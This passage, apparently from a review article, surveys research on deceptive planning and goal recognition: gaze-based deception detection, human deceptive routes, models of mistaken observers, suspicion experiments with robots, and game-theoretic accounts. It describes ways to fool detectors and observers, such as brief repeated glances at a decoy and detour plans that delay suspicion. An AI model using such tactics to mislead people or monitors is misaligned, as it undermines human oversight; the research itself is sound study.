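The table shows the average probability that each model gave the real goal over the course of a game.

| Model | Honest moves and gaze | Deceptive moves, honest gaze | Deceptive moves and gaze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moves only | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Gaze only, at face value | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Gaze only, discounted | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Moves and gaze at face value | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
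| Moves and discounted gaze | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

When people deceived only with their moves, their gaze was slightly better evidence of their goal than their route. When they deceived with both, treating their gaze as honest lowered the probability of the real goal from 0.40 to 0.30. Discounting the gaze raised it to 0.41, which is no better than ignoring gaze. When people were honest and the program had only their gaze to go on, discounting it lowered the probability from 0.62 to 0.43.

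Gaze was more useful early in the game. In the first fifth, the models that included gaze did better than those that used only moves in all three rounds, even the third, probably because most players didn't begin to disguise their gaze until later.

Le and colleagues also tried reducing the program's confidence when a route was inefficient, using Masters and Sardina's formula for irrational actors, but this made the results slightly worse. The formula makes the probabilities of all the goals more equal, so it can weaken belief in a decoy but can't make the real goal the most probable one. The honesty degree is different for each goal, so it can change which goal is most probable.

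### Ticket to Ride

The second study used recordings of 40 people playing Ticket to Ride in pairs. In 20 recordings, the player didn't know that their opponent could see their gaze, and in 20 the player knew and tried to mislead the opponent. Unlike players in the navigation game, these players had a real opponent who could block them.

The table also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model separates the routes a player later claimed from everything else on the screen. Its maximum is 1.

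| Model | Honest gaze: probability | Honest gaze: area | Deceptive gaze: probability | Deceptive gaze: area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moves only | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Gaze only, at face value | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Gaze only, discounted | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Moves and gaze at face value | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Moves and discounted gaze | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

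With deceptive gaze, the best model gave the claimed routes a higher probability than the earlier model did in 19 of the 20 games, judging by the reported test statistic. With honest gaze, the difference was not statistically significant.

Across both studies, the best model did clearly better than the earlier model on probability in the two conditions with deceptive gaze, and about as well in the other three. Its area was smaller than the earlier model's in one condition, when people in the navigation game deceived with their moves but not their eyes (0.34 compared with 0.38).

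Gaze helped much more here than in the navigation game. Le and colleagues suggest this is because players could easily remember one red square on a small grid but had to keep looking back at their routes on a map of North America.

However, the model did better with deceivers than with honest players, which is odd. Its advantage may not come entirely from detecting deception. The screen also showed cards, tickets and player profiles, which the test counted as wrong answers. Players presumably looked at these for a long time to read them, so a rule that discounts long looks would remove many wrong answers even if nobody was deceiving. The large gain in area with honest players is consistent with this.

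### How people deceive

In the navigation game, Le and colleagues observed three ways of deceiving with gaze. Some players scattered their gaze over the whole screen or all the destinations, some looked near the real goal but not at it, and others stared at a decoy. The first two are forms of dissimulation, and the third is simulation. Newn, Allison and colleagues (2018), in *Looks can be deceiving*, had already identified eight strategies in Ticket to Ride, which worked to varying degrees.

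The most detailed record of deceptive movement is a drawing study from 2006, *Recognizing Deception in Trajectories*. Jian, Matsuka and Nickerson gave each of 25 graduate students 24 sheets showing a starting point, a target and two decoys. On some sheets, the students drew the route they would normally take, and on the others, a route that would not give away the target. Three researchers then coded the deceptive routes for 38 features. One route could have many of these features, so they are not 38 separate strategies. The table shows how often some of them appeared in each layout.

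| Feature | Line | Line with obstacles | Circle | Triangle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starts by moving away from the target | 80% | 72% | 80% | 75% |
| Goes straight to a decoy first | 71% | 24% | 61% | 73% |
| Uses both decoys | 67% | 33% | 67% | 72% |
| Makes a sudden turn | 63% | 69% | 57% | 65% |
| Passes midway between the target and a decoy | 27% | 11% | 7% | 12% |

Most of these people used the crudest planner's strategy, which is to go to a decoy first (Masters and Sardina's decoy-first strategy). Using both decoys makes the route even longer. It is shorter to walk up the middle of the grid to (5,10), midway between R and D, but few people drew a route through such a point. One student described the aim as "doodling lines all over the place", while another headed for a decoy and turned away at the last minute. *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (2019) describes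 the same late switch in people who were asked to deceive with hand movements.

The task may have encouraged this extravagance, since the students were told to be creative and faced no penalty for drawing a longer line. Jian and colleagues remark that some routes looked blatantly suspicious. A companion study with 33 participants, *Towards deceptive intention* (Jian, Matsuka and colleagues, 2006), found that most of them thought avoiding suspicion was more important than deceiving, a concern that is left out of planners designed for a naive observer.

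People's deceptive routes in the navigation game were effective against a cost-based recogniser. They reduced the probability it gave the real goal to 0.35, while guessing would give 0.17 to 0.33, depending on the number of destinations. The estimate was 0.40 in the third round, perhaps because people planned worse routes when they also had to control their eyes, although half of the maps were different.

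An observer could exploit deceivers' habit of starting in the wrong direction, but only if deception is common. Suppose an actor has two equally likely goals on opposite sides. Honest actors always step towards their real goal, while four in five deceivers first step away from theirs and the rest step towards it. The observer should guess the goal that the actor stepped away from only if more than 62.5% of actors are deceivers.

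### Telling a fake from an honest signal

Recent work on gaze and intention often assumes a cooperative user. In *MindEye-OmniAssist* (2025), for example, a person looks at a kettle and a cup to tell a robot arm to pour water. In *Eye Movements as Indicators of Deception*, Foucher, de Leon-Martinez and Moro (2025) instead studied people who were not always honest. Participants chose a card numbered from 1 to 6, then used only their eyes to reveal it, conceal it or suggest a different one. In one experiment, 87 people faced a computer with their heads on a chin rest; in the other, 36 wore eye-tracking glasses and faced an experimenter.

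A machine-learning program distinguished concealing from revealing with 74% accuracy in the first experiment and 64% in the second, where guessing would give about 50%. The most useful signs were the number, length and size of the eyes' jumps between fixations, and the maximum pupil size. When the program also had to recognise faking, its accuracy fell to between 46% and 49%, compared with about 35% for guessing. Foucher and colleagues point out that faking and revealing produce similar eye movements. In both cases, the person is trying to draw attention to a card.

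This result doesn't show that the program could find the hidden card, because it analysed only the moments when the chosen card was on the screen. The comparison also includes no natural gaze, since people revealing their card were deliberately signalling too.

### Beating the detector

All these participants deceived because researchers or the rules of a game gave them a reason to, and they had little to lose by failing. Someone with more at stake could practise. To keep the decoy's honesty degree high, a deceiver could look at it often but briefly. If each look lasted 300 milliseconds and the program used the average, the decoy would keep an honesty degree of 0.92. A bolder deceiver could stare at the real goal so that the program would discount it. Le and colleagues did not test people who knew the rule or who played against the program repeatedly.

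People may still find it hard to control their gaze completely, because they have to look at a complicated map to use it. Members of the same research group wrote in The Conversation that players' attempts to deceive with their eyes fooled the group's program less than they fooled people. However, a deceiver with only a few goals to remember hardly needs to look at the real one.

### Honest people under suspicion

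The rule for detecting a deceiver can also give the wrong result for an honest person. If an honest actor heading for R looks at R for 400 milliseconds while thinking, and at D for 300, the discount lowers the gaze probability for R from 0.7 to 0.16. People may also look away from something because they lack confidence or because of cultural norms. Duran, Dale and colleagues (2013), in *Exploring the movement dynamics of deception*, noted that research had not established any single nonverbal cue as a reliable sign of deception.

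Le and colleagues found that average honesty scores were lower when people disguised their gaze, but they do not report how often the measure would wrongly flag an honest person. When few people are deceiving, even a modest error rate can mean that most of the people flagged are honest. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 74% of honest people and 74% of deceivers, and 10 of 1,000 travellers are deceivers. It would flag about seven deceivers and 257 honest travellers. Foucher and colleagues warn against using such methods as the sole basis for deciding guilt.

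People who have nothing to hide also lose privacy when they are watched in this way. In 2018, accurate eye trackers cost as little as 125 Australian dollars, and manufacturers were already building them into laptops and headsets. People can choose not to click on something, but they can't use a screen without looking at it. In *Evaluating Real-Time Gaze Representations to Infer Intentions in Competitive Turn-Based Strategy Games*, Newn, Velloso and colleagues add that the technology can't distinguish close attention from absent-minded looking, so it may attribute intentions to people who have none.

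Asking for consent to eye tracking makes gaze less reliable as evidence, because people who know they are being tracked can disguise where they look. The recordings of undisguised gaze in the game Ticket to Ride came from players who knew that researchers were tracking their eyes, but not that their opponent could see the result.

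## What human observers believe and when they become suspicious

A goal recogniser can estimate either the actor's most probable goal or the goal that a person watching would think it is pursuing. Deceptive and legible planners need the second estimate, but most use a formula designed for the first. *Extended Goal Recognition* (Masters, Kirley and Smith, 2021) proposed a separate model of a human observer, which should make the mistakes that people make.

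The model keeps the cost difference but changes how the observer carries its beliefs from one step to the next, what it notices and what it remembers.

### Beliefs that outlast the evidence

The cost-difference formula goes back to the original prior every time the actor moves. In the extended model, the posterior after each step becomes the prior for the next one. The model also replaces the constant β with the observer's *confidence*, which depends on whether the actor did what the observer expected:

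β = exp(a − b − c),

where a is the cost of reaching the observer's favourite goal from the actor's previous position, b is the cost from its new position, and c is the cost of the move. If the actor steps straight towards that goal, β is 1. If it steps directly away, β is exp(−2), or 0.14, so the observer gives far less weight to evidence from a step that surprises it.

Suppose an actor on the grid is heading for R. It takes one step right from (5,0), walks up the next column and then turns left along the top row. The table shows the probability that each of three observers assigns to R.

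| Actor's position | Steps left to R | Original formula | Beliefs carried forward | Carried forward, with confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (6,10) | 6 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| (4,10) | 4 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| (1,10) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| (0,10), the real goal | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With the full model, a single false step leaves the observer certain of D even after the actor has reached R. Masters and colleagues give a similar example, in which an actor zigzags between two goals and then arrives at a third. Under the original formula, the most probable goal changes repeatedly and is the right one at the end, while the extended model still gives a probability of 0.96 to the goal it first ranked most probable.

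They argue that the probabilities from one step should become the priors for the next. This is right only if the new likelihood covers just the new step. Their formula multiplies the updated prior by a likelihood for the whole remembered journey, so it counts the actor's first step again after every later step. With a constant β, an observer that counted each step once would get the same results as the original formula, because the wasted steps add up. The persistence in the third column of probabilities therefore comes from double counting rather than Bayes' rule.

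People may well make this error. Masters and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which human observers ruled out goals too quickly, committed to one too soon and kept believing in it after the evidence pointed elsewhere. But a person seems less likely to keep believing in D after watching the actor stop at R. The model doesn't account for stopping, so its prediction that the belief would persist seems more plausible where the observer can't easily check the outcome.

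### Noticing and remembering

An ordinary recogniser records everything it can observe. The extended model allows for several things happening at once, of which the observer records only one. It picks the observation with the highest value of

share of attention × relevance.

An event's share of attention is its conspicuousness divided by the total conspicuousness of everything happening at that moment. Relevance measures how well the event fits what the observer has already recorded. It is 1 if the recorded events could all belong to an efficient plan for some candidate goal, and lower if they imply an inefficient plan even for the best-fitting goal.

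Suppose the actor has a confederate, and the observer has already recorded the confederate moving at (7,2). A moment later, the confederate is at (7,4) and the actor is at (3,4). A route from the start through (7,2) and (7,4) to D takes the optimal 15 steps, so the confederate's new position has a relevance of 1. A route through (7,2) and (3,4) to R takes 19 steps, so the actor's position has a relevance of 15/19, or 0.79. If both are equally conspicuous, the observer records the confederate again and misses the actor. Each recorded movement by the confederate also makes the false story more coherent, so the actor's movements seem even less relevant.

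At every step, the model multiplies the strength of each recorded event by a number below 1 and deletes any event whose strength falls below a threshold. The observer usually forgets the oldest events first, but a very striking one can outlast newer ones. When it has forgotten where the actor started, it measures costs from the first position it remembers. An observer that remembered the whole journey to (7,10) would calculate a probability of 0.98 for D. If it remembered only the four steps from (7,6) upwards, they would not help it distinguish between the two goals, because they bring the actor equally close to both.

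### The vanishing ball

Deceptive planners usually assume a naive observer, but magicians deceive audiences who expect to be deceived. *Extended Goal Recognition: Lessons from Magic* (Masters, Smith and Kirley, 2021) uses nine tricks to explain the parts of its model and the psychology behind them.

In one trick, a magician tosses and catches a ball twice, then pretends to toss it a third time. Most people report seeing the ball leave the magician's hand and never come down, although it stayed in the hand.

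The model can explain this with two candidate goals, throwing the ball and keeping it. Suppose the audience starts with no preference and each real throw multiplies the odds of "throw" by ten. After two throws, the odds are 100 to 1. On the third toss, people register the rising hand because it is more conspicuous than the ball hidden inside it and fits what they expect. They should then notice that there is no ball in the air. If this reduced the odds by a factor of ten, they would still be 10 to 1 in favour of a throw. If people also gave this surprise a weight of only 0.14, as the observer on the grid does for a step in the wrong direction, the odds would be about 73 to 1. Carrying beliefs forward is reasonable here because each toss is new evidence.

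Other tricks rely on the audience forgetting. A magician who claims to catch a bullet in his mouth first handles a cardboard sleeve, a container of pens, a wine glass and a small plate. Each object has an obvious purpose, and once it has served that purpose, the audience forgets what he did with it. In the magic paper, Masters and colleagues therefore make less relevant events fade faster from memory.

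They calculated the model's predictions for the game MindTrails but had not tested the model on people. In MindTrails, one player secretly tries to connect two points on a board with red tokens, which lie face down once placed, and the opponent tries to work out which two points they are. There were six possible pairs, so guessing would give each a probability of 0.17. After two turns, the ordinary recogniser gave the correct pair a probability of 0.21. The extended model gave a false pair 0.30 and the correct one 0.16.

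This shows that the model can be wrong in the way its designers intended, but not whether real players would choose the same false pair, or which parts of the model would be needed to explain that choice. A player who forgot the token colours could make the same mistake without any bias towards earlier beliefs.

### A defender that looks in the wrong place

A machine can also overlook things if it has to choose what to observe. Karabag, Milzman and Topcu (2025), in *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness*, studied a defender that directs its limited attention where it expects information to matter most. The defender multiplies its uncertainty about being in each possible situation by the difference between the best and worst choices available there, then picks the sensor that most reduces the sum of these products.

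In the main example, an attacker crosses an 11-by-11 grid towards a line, and the defender moves along the line to meet it. The attacker wants to arrive as far from the defender as possible. At each step, the defender can use a sensor to check either how far the attacker has advanced or how far it has moved sideways, but not both. The sensor is right 70% of the time.

In equilibrium, the attacker moves sideways only near the end, since the defender would have time to respond to an earlier move. The defender knows this and rarely checks for sideways movement early on, so an attacker that moves sideways then can go unnoticed.

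| Defender's information | Attacker's strategy | Average distance on arrival, slightly discounted for time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | Equilibrium | 0.89 |
| One sensor at a time | Equilibrium | 0.96 |
| One sensor at a time | Exploits the defender's beliefs | 2.88 |

Limited attention barely affects the defender's performance as long as the attacker behaves as expected, but the distance triples when the attacker does something else. When the defender finally checks the attacker's sideways position, it makes little use of the reading at first. It expects the attacker to be near the middle, so it treats a correct reading near the edge as sensor error. This resembles the low confidence in the extended model, although here it results from correct Bayesian reasoning with a wrong assumption about the attacker.

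Karabag and colleagues also ran 100 randomly generated games with simulated players. Exploiting the defender's beliefs helped the attacker however the defender chose its sensors. But they assume the attacker knows every reading the defender receives, and a real attacker would usually have to guess what the defender was looking at.

### People who have been warned

Two experiments show how people reason when they know an actor may be deceiving them. Liu and colleagues asked 69 participants to estimate an agent's destination after a quarter, half and three-quarters of its route, the same kind of task a naive recogniser performs. After a quarter of the route, people's accuracy was close to chance, even when the agent was honest. On average, people thought another destination was more likely than the honest agent's real one, but the recogniser did not. After three-quarters, the deceptive routes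 still misled people on average but no longer misled the recogniser.

The routes that confused the recogniser also confused people, but so did honest routes. Liu and colleagues suggest that participants suspected the honest agent of heading for a decoy. Participants may also have been confused because people can't judge shortest routes by eye as accurately as a program can calculate them. The experiment can't separate these explanations because everyone received the warning.

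Teo, Wu and colleagues compared warned and unwarned observers in *Leave a trace* (2025). In their first experiment, 100 people planned a route for someone taking a snack from a shared fridge back to their room. The researchers told half of them that the person was stealing the snack, would drop crumbs somewhere on the way back and wanted to avoid getting caught. This group's return routes were about two squares longer than the other group's, and often wandered around the kitchen so that the crumbs would not point to the thief's room.

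In the second experiment, 100 other people saw where the crumbs had fallen and judged which of two housemates had taken the snack. Those who knew that the thief might have tried to mislead them gave answers about ten points closer to "uncertain", the midpoint of a scale that ran 50 points in each direction.

Teo and colleagues expected warned detectives to imagine how a thief would plan a misleading route, then reason backwards from the crumbs. A model that did this predicted their average judgements well, but a simple formula did better using only four distances, those from each housemate to the fridge and to the crumbs. The warning may therefore have made people less confident without making them reason about deception in any detail. Lower confidence was sensible, since misleading routes leave less informative crumbs. The comparison concerns the detectives' certainty, not their accuracy.

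Legible motion also saved real people less effort than simulated ones. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot that shares control of a task with a person and moves in a way that shows which goal it has inferred. People could then recognise a correct inference earlier and leave the rest of the task to the robot, which reduced their effort by 27%, compared with 47% in a simulation.

### When people become suspicious

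Knowing which goal an observer thinks an actor has doesn't reveal whether the observer feels that something is wrong. In *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour* (2026), Masters, Gallagher and colleagues generated plans meant to arouse suspicion and showed them to 30 people. They treat suspicion as uncertainty about an actor's motives combined with a risk of harm, so some of the candidate goals in their tests are dangerous.

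*Loitering* is aimless behaviour near a dangerous goal. In the experiment, the actor takes an optimal route to the radius of maximum probability around that goal, moves randomly for a fixed number of steps and then finishes its task. An *obfuscating* actor keeps the dangerous goal about as probable as a safe one for as long as it can.

The researchers wrote a program that produces deceptive "shoe-tying" detours, named after the film detective who stops to tie a shoelace while following a suspect. The actor covers half of an optimal route to its real goal, then picks a random place that isn't a candidate goal and walks straight there. It repeats this until it is within the radius, then goes directly to the real goal.

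On the grid, an actor bound for R might walk up to (5,7), turn away to (8,5), then cover half of the remaining distance to R before turning away again. The published algorithm checks the distance only at the end of each detour, so the actor continues until a detour ends at a random place within the radius. About one in six places on the grid is within the radius, so the actor makes six detours on average.

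The participants watched videos from three domains. In a warehouse, robots could put boxes into storage or steal them. In a hospital, robots could go to a charging point or sabotage an MRI scanner. In a delivery network, trucks and planes carried three chemicals that could make an explosive if they all reached the same place. Participants could press "Suspicious" to alert security, and then "Stop". They could also press "Safe" to end the video. Each person saw five behaviours in every domain, which produced 430 valid trials.

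| Behaviour | Flagged as suspicious | Stopped | Steps before the flag | Actions between flag and stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct route to a safe goal | 23.0% | 12.6% | 13.6 ± 6.5 | 0.7 ± 0.8 |
| Direct route to a dangerous goal | 91.7% | 81.0% | 16.2 ± 6.6 | 2.5 ± 2.7 |
| Deception | 88.4% | 79.1% | 30.2 ± 16.7 | 4.4 ± 7.2 |
| Obfuscation | 84.7% | 74.1% | 23.9 ± 10.6 | 2.6 ± 3.1 |
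| Loitering | 87.4% | 81.6% | 22.3 ± 11.7 | 8.2 ± 9.5 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations, and the last two columns include only trials in which people pressed the relevant buttons.

People flagged deceptive actors almost as often as those that went straight to a dangerous goal, but after nearly twice as many steps. After raising the alarm, they watched loitering actors longest before stopping them. Masters and colleagues conclude that deception and obfuscation delay suspicion, and that loitering is the most suspicious behaviour.

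### Suspicion or recognition of danger

The percentages in the first column don't measure suspicion very well. Participants couldn't stop an actor until they had pressed "Suspicious", so someone who was sure that a robot was about to damage a scanner had to press the same button as someone who was merely uneasy. This would explain why people flagged the direct dangerous route most often, even though its purpose was the clearest.

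The time between the two button presses is a better measure, because it covers the period when people were worried but not yet ready to act. Loitering stands out on this measure, partly because of how the researchers designed it. A loitering actor stays near the dangerous goal for a fixed number of steps, while the other dangerous actors head straight for it once they are that close. Someone who raised the alarm when an actor came near the goal and stopped the actor on its final approach would wait longest between the two presses for a loiterer, however suspicious they found it.

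The delay before people flagged deception has a similar problem, because plans with detours are longer and the actor takes more steps before doing anything obviously dangerous. Masters and colleagues report in one place that the differences remained when they divided the number of steps by the length of the plan. Elsewhere they say that the domain mattered more than the behaviour after this adjustment, and give a p-value of 0.687 for behaviour. But the F statistic printed beside it, 7.67, would give a p-value below 0.001. If the F statistic is right, plan length does not fully explain the delay.

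There is also some evidence that deceptive and obfuscating actors get closer to a dangerous goal before people raise the alarm. At that point they were on average 11 to 12 steps from the nearest one, compared with almost 15 for direct and loitering actors. A combined comparison was statistically significant, but the standard deviations were about 8 to 11 steps, so many individual cases went the other way. Deceptive actors took longer to arouse suspicion than loitering ones. They also took longer than obfuscating ones, but that difference was not quite significant.

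All the participants had a reason to be suspicious, because the researchers told them that the actors knew they might be watched and that some of the robots might have been manipulated into theft or sabotage. Four of the five behaviours also led towards a dangerous goal, so a person who flagged every video would have been right 80% of the time. A hospital visitor who had not been warned might overlook a robot following a direct plan but notice one making strange detours. The extended model predicts the opposite, since it treats inefficient movements as less relevant and easier to forget. The experiment could hardly test this, because participants had been asked to watch the actors and had little else to look at.

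It is also unclear whether the plans that fooled people would have fooled a recogniser. The researchers did not report a recogniser's output for the same videos, and the detours don't depend on one. On the grid, 45% of the places the actor could detour to are on R's side of the middle column, where a naive recogniser would still rank R first. A person who saw the actor walk purposefully to such a place might conclude that it had a reason to go there, but the recogniser can't, because the place isn't on its list of goals.

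Obfuscating plans provide a closer test because they are designed to keep two goals equally probable for a recogniser. People flagged them about eight steps later than direct dangerous plans. Together with Liu and colleagues' results, this suggests that plans designed to be ambiguous to a recogniser are also ambiguous to people to some extent. But participants in the suspicion experiment never said which goal they thought was being pursued, so those who flagged a plan late could have held a false belief, been undecided, or guessed the goal and waited to be sure.

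### What a false alarm costs

Participants flagged 23% of the actors that were going directly to a safe goal and stopped 12.6% of them. The paper mentions no penalty for stopping a harmless actor, so participants had little reason to hold back.

As with detecting deception from eye movements, most alarms would be false if few actors were dangerous. If 10 of 1,000 robots were compromised and used deceptive plans, staff who reacted as the participants did would stop about eight of them and 125 harmless ones. This would be worthwhile only if each correct stop prevented, on average, more than about 16 times the harm caused by a mistaken one. That may be true of robots near an MRI scanner, where a mistake might mean a delay of a few minutes, but it is less likely for travellers in an airport, where each mistake means detaining an innocent person. Staff who rarely encountered a dangerous robot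 might also raise fewer false alarms than the participants did, but they would probably miss more real threats.

False alarms also depended on how well people understood the task. The odds that a participant flagged a safe plan were about 46 times as high in the delivery network as in the hospital, and six times as high as in the warehouse. A truck carrying several chemicals can look threatening even if it will deliver them to different places. In early tests, participants had trouble following what the vehicles were doing, so the researchers slowed the animations and rewrote the instructions.

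Masters and colleagues want to use plans like these to train security staff and recognition programs. They recommend concentrating on loitering, but people who are lost or waiting for a friend also wander without an obvious purpose. The experiment included no harmless loiterers, so it can't show how often observers would stop them.

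## Are deception and goal recognition one problem?

The eight cases all rely on a model that links behaviour to goals, but they differ in who uses the model and whom it describes.

| Case | Who models whom | Interests | What the observer knows or assumes | People took part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routes that hide a destination (Masters and Sardina) | Actor models observer | Conflict | Sees every position, expects honest and efficient travel | No, though later studies tested similar routes on people |
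| Misleading plans in general tasks (Price and colleagues) | Actor models observer | Conflict | Sees every action, doesn't expect deception | No |
| Obfuscated and legible plans (Kulkarni and colleagues) | Actor models observer | Conflict or agree | Knows the possible actions and goals, but its sensors miss details | No |
| Help with stacking blocks (Freedman and colleagues) | Observer models actor | Agree | Sees every move, expects a roughly efficient player | Yes, in an informal demonstration |
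| Counterplanning (Pozanco and colleagues) | Observer models actor | Conflict | Sees the opponent's actions, expects an efficient plan | No |
| Deciding when to commit (Bernardini and colleagues) | Each models the other | Conflict | Knows the possible routes, expects deception | No |
| Deceptive gaze (Le and colleagues) | Observer models actor | Conflict | Sees moves and gaze, treats long looks as suspicious | Yes, as actors |
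| Mistaken and suspicious observers (Masters and colleagues) | A program models a human observer | Conflict | Notices and remembers only some events | Yes, as observers |

Bernardini and colleagues' game is the only one of these methods in which each side fully models the other. The others mostly assume that one side's way of acting or reasoning is fixed. That assumption makes it much easier to defend the claim that deception and recognition are one problem.

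### One set of beliefs, several purposes

Sardina describes deceptive behaviour as the dual of goal recognition, since the actor can plan with the same probabilities that the observer uses to infer its goal. At the start of the grid, an actor can step left to make a naive observer believe its goal is R, step right to make the observer believe it is D, or go up to keep the observer unsure.

Miura and Zilberstein (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, turned this idea into a general definition. Their *observer-aware* planning problem adds three elements to an ordinary planning problem in which actions can have uncertain outcomes:

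- a set of *types*, which are the observer's hypotheses about the actor, such as its possible goals
- a function B, which gives the observer's probability for each type after any history of states and actions
- a reward R(s, a, b), which depends on the state s, the action a and the observer's belief b.

The actor looks for the behaviour with the highest expected total reward. If the reward rises as the observer becomes more certain of the real goal, the actor behaves legibly. Rewarding belief in a false goal produces simulation, and rewarding uncertainty produces dissimulation. An actor rewarded only for uncertainty could stand still, so the reward must also include progress with the task.

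The types don't have to be goals. In one example, a pedestrian wonders whether a driverless car approaching a crosswalk is aware of them. If it is, its most legible policy is to start braking immediately, even though it could brake later and still stop in time. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* later extended the framework to observers with limited perception and types that change over time, and *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2024) extended it to actors that can send messages as well as act.

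Planning against a Bayesian observer is hard even when the actor knows exactly how the observer reasons. Miura and Zilberstein prove that deciding whether the actor can earn a given reward within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input size. The problem is hard because the observer's belief can record everything that has happened. In the proof, the variables of a logical formula are set to true or false, alternately by the actor and at random. The observer permanently rules out one hypothesis for each variable set to false, so its final belief records every setting. The actor earns its reward only if those settings make the formula true.

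This difficulty does not arise on the grid, because the cost-difference formula depends only on the actor's current position. The reward for each cell is therefore fixed in advance, so an ordinary planner can find the best route.

In their own tests, an exact method failed to solve some problems within an hour, while a method based on random simulations found clearer behaviour than an ordinary planner on almost all of them. The tests covered legibility and related aims but not deception, and no people took part.

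This framework shows that misleading an observer and informing one are the same planning problem with different rewards. A 2018 taxonomy by Tathagata Chakraborti and colleagues similarly pairs legibility with obfuscation. But both are things an actor does, so neither work shows that deceiving is the same problem as recognising. Miura and Zilberstein call choosing such actions "orthogonal" to inferring another agent's intentions.

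### One game with two solutions

Braynov made the stronger claim in the title of his 2006 paper, *Adversarial planning and plan recognition: Two sides of the same coin*. *Game-theoretic Approach to Adversarial Plan Recognition* (Lisý, Píbil and colleagues, 2012) describes his game. An attacker moves through a network towards one of a few targets, and at each move the defender can remove one link. Both sides move at the same time, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Braynov argued that rational players would choose a Nash equilibrium, but he reported no experiments. His approach also needs a separate plan recognition program, so the game only determines how to respond to a plan that has already been recognised.

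Lisý and colleagues brought recognition into the game itself. An attacker carries out a plan, and at each step the observer chooses a sensor setting that is good at detecting some actions and poor at detecting others. Neither side sees the other's choices. The attacker's payoff is

value of the plan / (1 + number of actions correctly observed).

A plan worth 80 is therefore worth only 20 if the observer correctly identifies three of its actions.

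Solving this game gives a pair of equilibrium strategies and the probability of each plan given the observations. The strategies specify how the attacker should trade the value of a plan against the risk of detection and how the observer should choose its sensors. Both results come from the same calculation, because the attacker's equilibrium strategy determines how likely each plan is before the observer sees anything.

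For example, suppose plans A, B and C are worth 9, 9 and 7 to the attacker, and the observations alone give them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. An ordinary recogniser picks C. The method of Lisý and colleagues picks B, because a rational attacker would never choose a plan worth only 7.

This inference fails badly if the observer is wrong about the values. If C is really worth 10 to the attacker, the observer has ruled out the attacker's best plan, and no evidence can restore it.

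In tests on a simulated computer network with over 150,000 possible attack plans, the method ranked the actual plan first in 38.6% of runs, a good result with so many candidates. But the tests used only five attack plans, which the same method had selected as plausible choices for a rational attacker. The observer performed worst against the plan the method had rated least likely of the five.

### When the observer stops being naive

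The actor can use the recogniser's formula to plan its deception only if the observer reasons in a fixed way that the actor knows. Miura and Zilberstein make this condition explicit when they simplify a more general model, in which each agent has beliefs about the other's beliefs. To reduce it to observer-aware planning, they assume that the observer only watches, that the actor knows how the observer interprets what it sees, and that both sides can see everything relevant. Kulkarni and colleagues similarly assume that an actor watched by both a friend and an adversary knows both observers' sensors and prior knowledge.

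Miura and Zilberstein also give an example in which the assumption fails. An actor heads for Y to make an observer believe that Y is its goal, but an observer that expects manipulation may conclude that the goal is X. They reply that B can be any function, so it could include the observer's suspicion.

This reply works if the actor knows how suspicious the observer is, but that suspicion should depend on how often actors deceive. Ang and colleagues note that an observer needs to know the attacker's strategy to judge how likely an action is for each target. In Bayes' rule, the probability of the behaviour given the goal describes that strategy. Each side's calculation therefore depends on the other's, and solving both together means finding an equilibrium.

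This is the best argument for treating deception and recognition as one problem, but it also changes what deception can achieve. Suppose R and D are equally likely. An actor bound for D always steps right, while one bound for R steps right half the time and left the other half. An observer that knows these proportions draws the following conclusions:

| Goal | First step | How often | Probability the observer gives the real goal |
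| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R | Left | 25% | 1 |
| R | Right | 25% | 1/3 |
| D | Right | 50% | 2/3 |

The feint works when an actor bound for R steps right, because the observer then gives R a probability of only 1/3. But averaged over all cases, the observer gives the real goal a probability of 2/3, up from an initial 1/2.

If an observer knows the actor's strategy and correctly applies Bayes' rule, the average probability it gives the real goal can't fall below its starting value, whatever that strategy is. The actor does best by revealing nothing, for example by walking up the middle whatever its goal is. Dissimulation can therefore work every time against such an observer, but simulation can succeed in one case only by revealing more about the real goal in others.

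The pruned routes that deceived a recogniser 100% of the time depended on the observer having the wrong model of the actor. Most research on deceptive planning studies how to exploit such errors. A theory in which both sides understand each other perfectly doesn't cover that kind of deception.

### Why deceiving is not the same as detecting

Knowing how to produce a deceptive plan doesn't tell an observer how to detect one. A deceptive actor needs only one plan that works, while the observer has to consider every explanation for what it sees. A step right from (5,0) might come from an honest actor bound for D, a deceptive one bound for R, or a lost one. To choose between these explanations, the observer needs to know how common each kind of actor is, which the deceptive actor never has to calculate.

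The experiments support this distinction. Serina and colleagues knew exactly how their attacks worked, but their correction recovered little of the lost accuracy. When people in the navigation game tried to deceive with both their moves and their eyes, Le and colleagues' rule for discounting long looks did no better than ignoring gaze.

The two tasks can also differ greatly in difficulty. In Miura and Zilberstein's framework, a Bayesian observer with a table of probabilities can update its belief after each action by multiplying and rescaling a few numbers, but choosing the best sequence of actions to influence that belief is PSPACE-complete.

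A deceptive planner can still help a defender by generating training examples. Cao and colleagues' observer improved by learning from deceptive journeys, and Masters and colleagues want to use suspicious plans to train security staff. But an observer trained this way may learn one planner's patterns and miss a person who deceives differently.

### A better recogniser can be a worse model of the observer

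A recogniser tries to identify the actor's goal, while a deceiver needs to predict the observer's belief about that goal. Masters and Vered list these two purposes among the assumptions that researchers tend to confuse. When an actor bound for R reaches (7,6), a naive observer believes its goal is D. A recogniser that identified R despite the feint would not help the actor predict this observer's belief.

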